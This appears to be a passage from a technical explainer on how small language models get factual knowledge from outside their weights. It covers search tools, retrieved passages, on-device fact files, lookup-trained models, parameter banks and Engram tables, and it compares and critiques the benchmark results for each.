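Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, gave models of several sizes a search tool and asked them questions that combine facts from more than one page. Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B searched 1.7 times per question on average and Qwen3 32B about 3 times, although the smaller model stores fewer facts and so depends more on the tool. The researchers also found invented answers and badly formed tool calls in the small models' attempts. On HotpotQA, a standard set of such questions, the 1.7B model scored 42.3 and the 32B model 60.3 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

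Training the small model on the large one's successful attempts raised its score only to 47.9. The large model often answers partly from memory, and a small model that copies this habit lacks the same facts. Liu and colleagues then kept only the attempts in which the large model looked everything up, dropping any with phrases like "I remember". A 1.7B model trained on the remaining attempts scored 57.6, close to the 32B model's score. The same change raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 47.1 to 53.0, though the model did worse on one of the other six tests.

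Another test let the models skip searches when they were confident. When the 1.7B model answered its most confident 5% of queries from memory, its score fell by 4.8 points, and at 10% it fell by 15. The 32B model lost 0.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. A 3B model probably needs to search almost every time, because even the answers it seems most confident in are unreliable.

### Finding the right text

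To see how much depends on the search, Liu and colleagues collected 926 questions that the 32B model had answered correctly and gave the 1.7B model the evidence the larger model had found. The 1.7B model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. The 47.9% matches the trained 1.7B model's score on a different set of 500 questions, so some of the gain may come from choosing questions that a larger model could answer. Even so, the small model answered correctly much more often when it was given good evidence than when it had to find evidence on its own.

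Small models with web search can answer many questions that need only one search, but long searches are still hard for them. The 1.7B model in *Lucy* (2025), trained to use web search, answers 78.3% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Without search, SmolLM2 1.7B scores 2.1% on the cleaned-up version of that test, according to *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires following clues across many documents, Liu and colleagues' best small models scored about 10 and Qwen3 32B scored 21.

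### Reading what it finds

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models a passage containing the correct answer, so a failed search could not cause errors. With the passage, Qwen 2.5 3B correctly answered only 12.8% of the questions it had got wrong unaided, and it incorrectly answered 46% of those it had got right. Qwen 2.5 7B did little better, with 14.6% and 42%.

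The 12.8% is probably too low. Pandey used a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet found a passage containing the answer to 76% of the questions. Many of those passages probably contained the right name or year by coincidence, as when a question asks when a university was founded and the passage describes a 1938 football match. Half the questions came from HotpotQA, where one passage is often not enough. Exact-match scoring and running the Qwen models at 4 bits may also have lowered the figure.

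The lost answers are more serious, because real searches also return irrelevant passages. With an ordinary search, Qwen 2.5 3B lost 54% of the answers it had known. Its overall score was 19.5% with no passages, 12.0% with them, and 12.5% when it was also told to ignore unhelpful ones. Searching for every question can therefore make a small model worse if it hasn't been trained to search, though Liu and colleagues found it the best policy for models that have. When they replaced 10% of the search results with failed ones, untrained models lost about 12 points and models trained to look everything up lost about 2.

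How much a small model gains from retrieval also depends on the measure. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them retrieved text. The smaller models gained more in the probability they assigned to the correct answer, while the larger ones gained more in how often they picked it from a list. Retrieved text seems to raise the probability a small model assigns to the right answer, but not always enough for the model to pick it.

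### Trusting a bad source

When a search returns the wrong entry, a model that has learned to copy from its source will usually copy the error. Feldman and colleagues found that a 360-million-parameter model trained to take facts from a database made most of its errors on PopQA by fetching the wrong fact. It rarely misused a correct one.

*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone or tablet and retrieves passages from clinical guidelines. Adding these passages lowered scores on HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers against doctors' criteria, by 0.01 for a 4B model and 0.10 for a 33B one. One reason is that the model tends to repeat the passage instead of reasoning about it. The team kept retrieval anyway, because a nurse can check each claim against the guideline it came from.

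None of these experiments tested small models on well-written but false pages. Liu and colleagues say their method assumes accurate search results, which the open web does not guarantee. A 3B model stores few facts that could help it catch an error, so for now the choice of source matters more for it than for a large model.

### A fact file beside the model

OpenBallast, an open project, packages facts in a file stored on the same device as the model, which avoids relying on the open web. Its *ballast-t0* file contains Wikidata entries, each with a name, a short description, aliases and a prominence rank, and comes in eight sizes. The project also offers *ballast-t1*, a version made of text passages, which ranges from 0.66 gigabytes for 75,000 articles to 11.86 gigabytes for about 7 million, roughly as many as English Wikipedia has.

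The project's own page gives these results for about 50,000 questions.

| Models | Unaided | With the fact file |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 2B | 61% | 87% to 91% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 66% | 87% to 91% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 68% | 87% to 91% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 9B | 32% to 54% | 77% to 83% |

OpenBallast concludes that most of the difference between small and large models is memorized trivia. The Gemma results support this only weakly, because the models' unaided scores are so close. On Li's tier 3 questions, Gemma 3 12B beats Gemma 3 4B by 22 points, but on OpenBallast's questions, the Gemma 4 models with the same nominal sizes are 2 points apart. Most of OpenBallast's questions must therefore cover facts that all three models know, facts that none of them knows, or answers that are easy to guess. The Qwen3.5 results are better evidence, since the gap between the models shrinks from 22 points without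 the file to 6 points with it.

The same problem affects the claim that Gemma 4 2B with a 470-megabyte file beats the 12B model alone, a gain that would otherwise take about 19 gigabytes of extra parameters. The 2B model trailed the 12B model by only 7 points. The claim comes from a test with a real lookup, and the page does not give the score from that test. The 87% to 91% figures may come from a simpler setup in which the program gave each model the right entry.

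Independent experiments also find that outside facts help small models, but the gains vary widely. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), passages from English Wikipedia raised a 1.4B base model's average on seven knowledge-heavy tests only from 46.9% to 49.2%. Passages from a large collection of web text lowered it slightly. Gains as large as OpenBallast's seem to require a source that contains nearly every answer and a model that can use it, and OpenBallast's test appears to have both.

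OpenBallast also reports that the file reduced the rate of invented answers to answerable questions from 24% to 7%, but that the models invented more answers to questions with no answer. A relevant-looking entry may lead a model to answer when it should decline.

### Models trained to look facts up

A search tool adds facts to a model that has already used parameters to memorize others. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep a model from memorizing specific facts during pre-training. They used a language model to mark such facts, including the date and place of Napoleon's birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact became a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, for a total of 54.6 million entries.

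They then trained small models on the marked text with a changed objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token x_t after reading the text before it, and M is the set of positions that hold looked-up values. Because the loss leaves out those positions, the model gains by learning when to write a lookup and what to ask for, but not by memorizing the values. In use, the model writes an entity and a relation, the program returns the closest match from the database, and the model continues its sentence with that value in its context.

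On FActScore, which measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, the 382-million-parameter version of the lookup model scored 31.9. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 14.0, and Llama 2 7B scored 34.0. The comparison with Llama 2 favors the small model, which trained on Wikipedia, a good source for biographies, while Llama 2 trained on general web text. In a separate test at 355 million parameters, the lookup model did better on biographies than an ordinary model with retrieved Wikipedia articles (23.9 against 20.1). It did worse at completing statements with a missing fact (58.7 against 75.8), perhaps because whole articles cover more than short entries do.

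The newer model from Feldman and colleagues looks up facts without writing a query. When it needs a fact, it produces a special token, and the program uses the model's internal numbers at that token to find the nearest entry in a store. The program then inserts the short piece of text it retrieved, and the model continues. The default store has 240 million entries from Wikipedia. With 360 million parameters, the model scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini, while an ordinary version trained on the same text scored 1.3%.

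With the store switched off, the score fell to 0.5%, so the facts are outside the weights. The model therefore depends heavily on the store, but it still doesn't always look facts up when it should. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. *KARLA* (2026) applies a similar idea for people who already have a database and want a model to answer from it.

### Banks of parameters

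Pouransari and colleagues, at Apple, keep the facts in parameters but load only a few of those parameters at a time. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 topics, split each into 16 narrower ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each topic on the levels they use has its own block of parameters. A small program uses the text of a question to find its topic on each level, then temporarily adds the matching blocks to the feed-forward layers of the main model, which the researchers call the anchor.

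During training, a document updates only the anchor and the blocks for its own topics, so text about football doesn't disturb a block about chemistry. A 1.4B model alone scored 17% on the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text. It scored 83% with a bank of 21.1 billion parameters, from which it loads 153 million at a time.

The gains on broader tests are smaller. A 160-million-parameter anchor scored 34.1% on the knowledge-heavy tests without a bank and 40.3% with a bank of 4.6 billion parameters, almost matching the 40.9% of an ordinary 410-million-parameter model. The method also works on models that have already been trained. A bank of 14.1 billion parameters raised Llama 3.2 1B from 46.6% to 50.5% on the same tests, but lowered its score on tests of common knowledge by about a point.

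The bank's 21.1 billion parameters take up about 42 gigabytes, but most of them can stay in slow storage. The blocks for broad topics, which change least often, can sit in faster memory. On a data-center processor, fetching and using the blocks added less than 10% to the time for a short answer.

### Lookup tables for names

DeepSeek's Engram module looks up short sequences of tokens instead of topics. Its input is the last two or three tokens of the text so far. A fixed formula turns each sequence into row numbers in very large tables, and the module joins those rows into one list of numbers, e. It then decides how much of e to use:

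$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\,W_V e$$

Here h is the list of the model's own numbers at that position, d is the length of that list, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, "norm" rescales a list to a standard size, and σ gives a value between 0 and 1. Different sequences can share a row, so the rows may not fit the context. When they don't, α falls towards 0 and the model mostly ignores them. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), α tends to be high for names that span several tokens and for set phrases.

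If "Hunan Normal University" were three tokens, the table could store information about that university. But the model would fetch the same row whatever the question, so the layers above would still have to extract the founding year from that row.

Cheng and colleagues compared models that each use 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same text. A dense model scored 33.0% on TriviaQA and 15.1% on PopQA. A mixture-of-experts model without Engram tables scored 48.8% and 19.2%. A model with 39.5 billion parameters in total, including 18.5 billion in Engram tables, scored 51.8% and 21.2%. This largest model had probably not finished learning, since its lead in training was still growing at the end. The tables work best as a supplement. Smaller models did best when the tables held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token, and did worse when the tables held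 nearly all of them.

The tables can be stored in a server's ordinary memory because the row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can fetch the rows early. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion Engram parameters in a released model, which also looks up sequences of four tokens.

### Whether the store counts towards a model's size

The table compares each design with a similar model that lacks the store. The tests differ from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row.

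| Design | Parameters in use at once | Store | Test | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written lookups | 382 million | 54.6 million text facts | FActScore | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| Lookups by internal numbers | 360 million | 240 million text entries | SimpleQA Verified | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| Topic blocks | 1.4 billion, plus 153 million fetched | 21.1 billion parameters | Knowledge-heavy tests | 51.3 | 54.9 |
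| Engram | 3.8 billion | 18.5 billion parameters | TriviaQA | 48.8 | 51.8 |

In the third row, both models trained for the same time, and the one without the store has an extra block of the same size that it uses for every question.

A text store has no parameters, so it should not count towards the model's size, but a fair description still gives the store's size in bytes. Feldman and colleagues compress the key for each entry to what appears to be 96 or 240 bytes, so the keys to 240 million entries would take about 23 or 58 gigabytes. The 360-million-parameter model takes less than 1 gigabyte.

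Apple's topic blocks are parameters, but counting them all would greatly overstate how much the model knows. In tests, the 160-million-parameter anchor with its 4.6-billion-parameter bank performs like an ordinary 410-million-parameter model, so each bank parameter contributed about a twentieth as much as an ordinary one on those tests. The bank helps much more with rare facts, such as atomic numbers. The clearest way to report the model's size is to list the anchor, the fetched blocks and the bank separately.

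Engram's parameters did about as well on factual recall as the experts they replaced, so they should count in full towards the parameter total for recall, but not towards the computation per token.

Apple says that AFM 3 Core Advanced, a new model for phones, keeps 20 billion parameters in flash storage and activates 1 to 4 billion of them, choosing a set for each prompt and revising it from time to time. Its sister model, AFM 3 Core, is an ordinary dense model with 3 billion parameters. Li's line predicts a score of 45% for a 20B model and 34% for a 4B model. If AFM 3 Core Advanced reliably activates the parameters that hold the needed fact, its score should be close to 45%. Apple's announcement includes human ratings of the model's speech and dictation but no test of factual recall.
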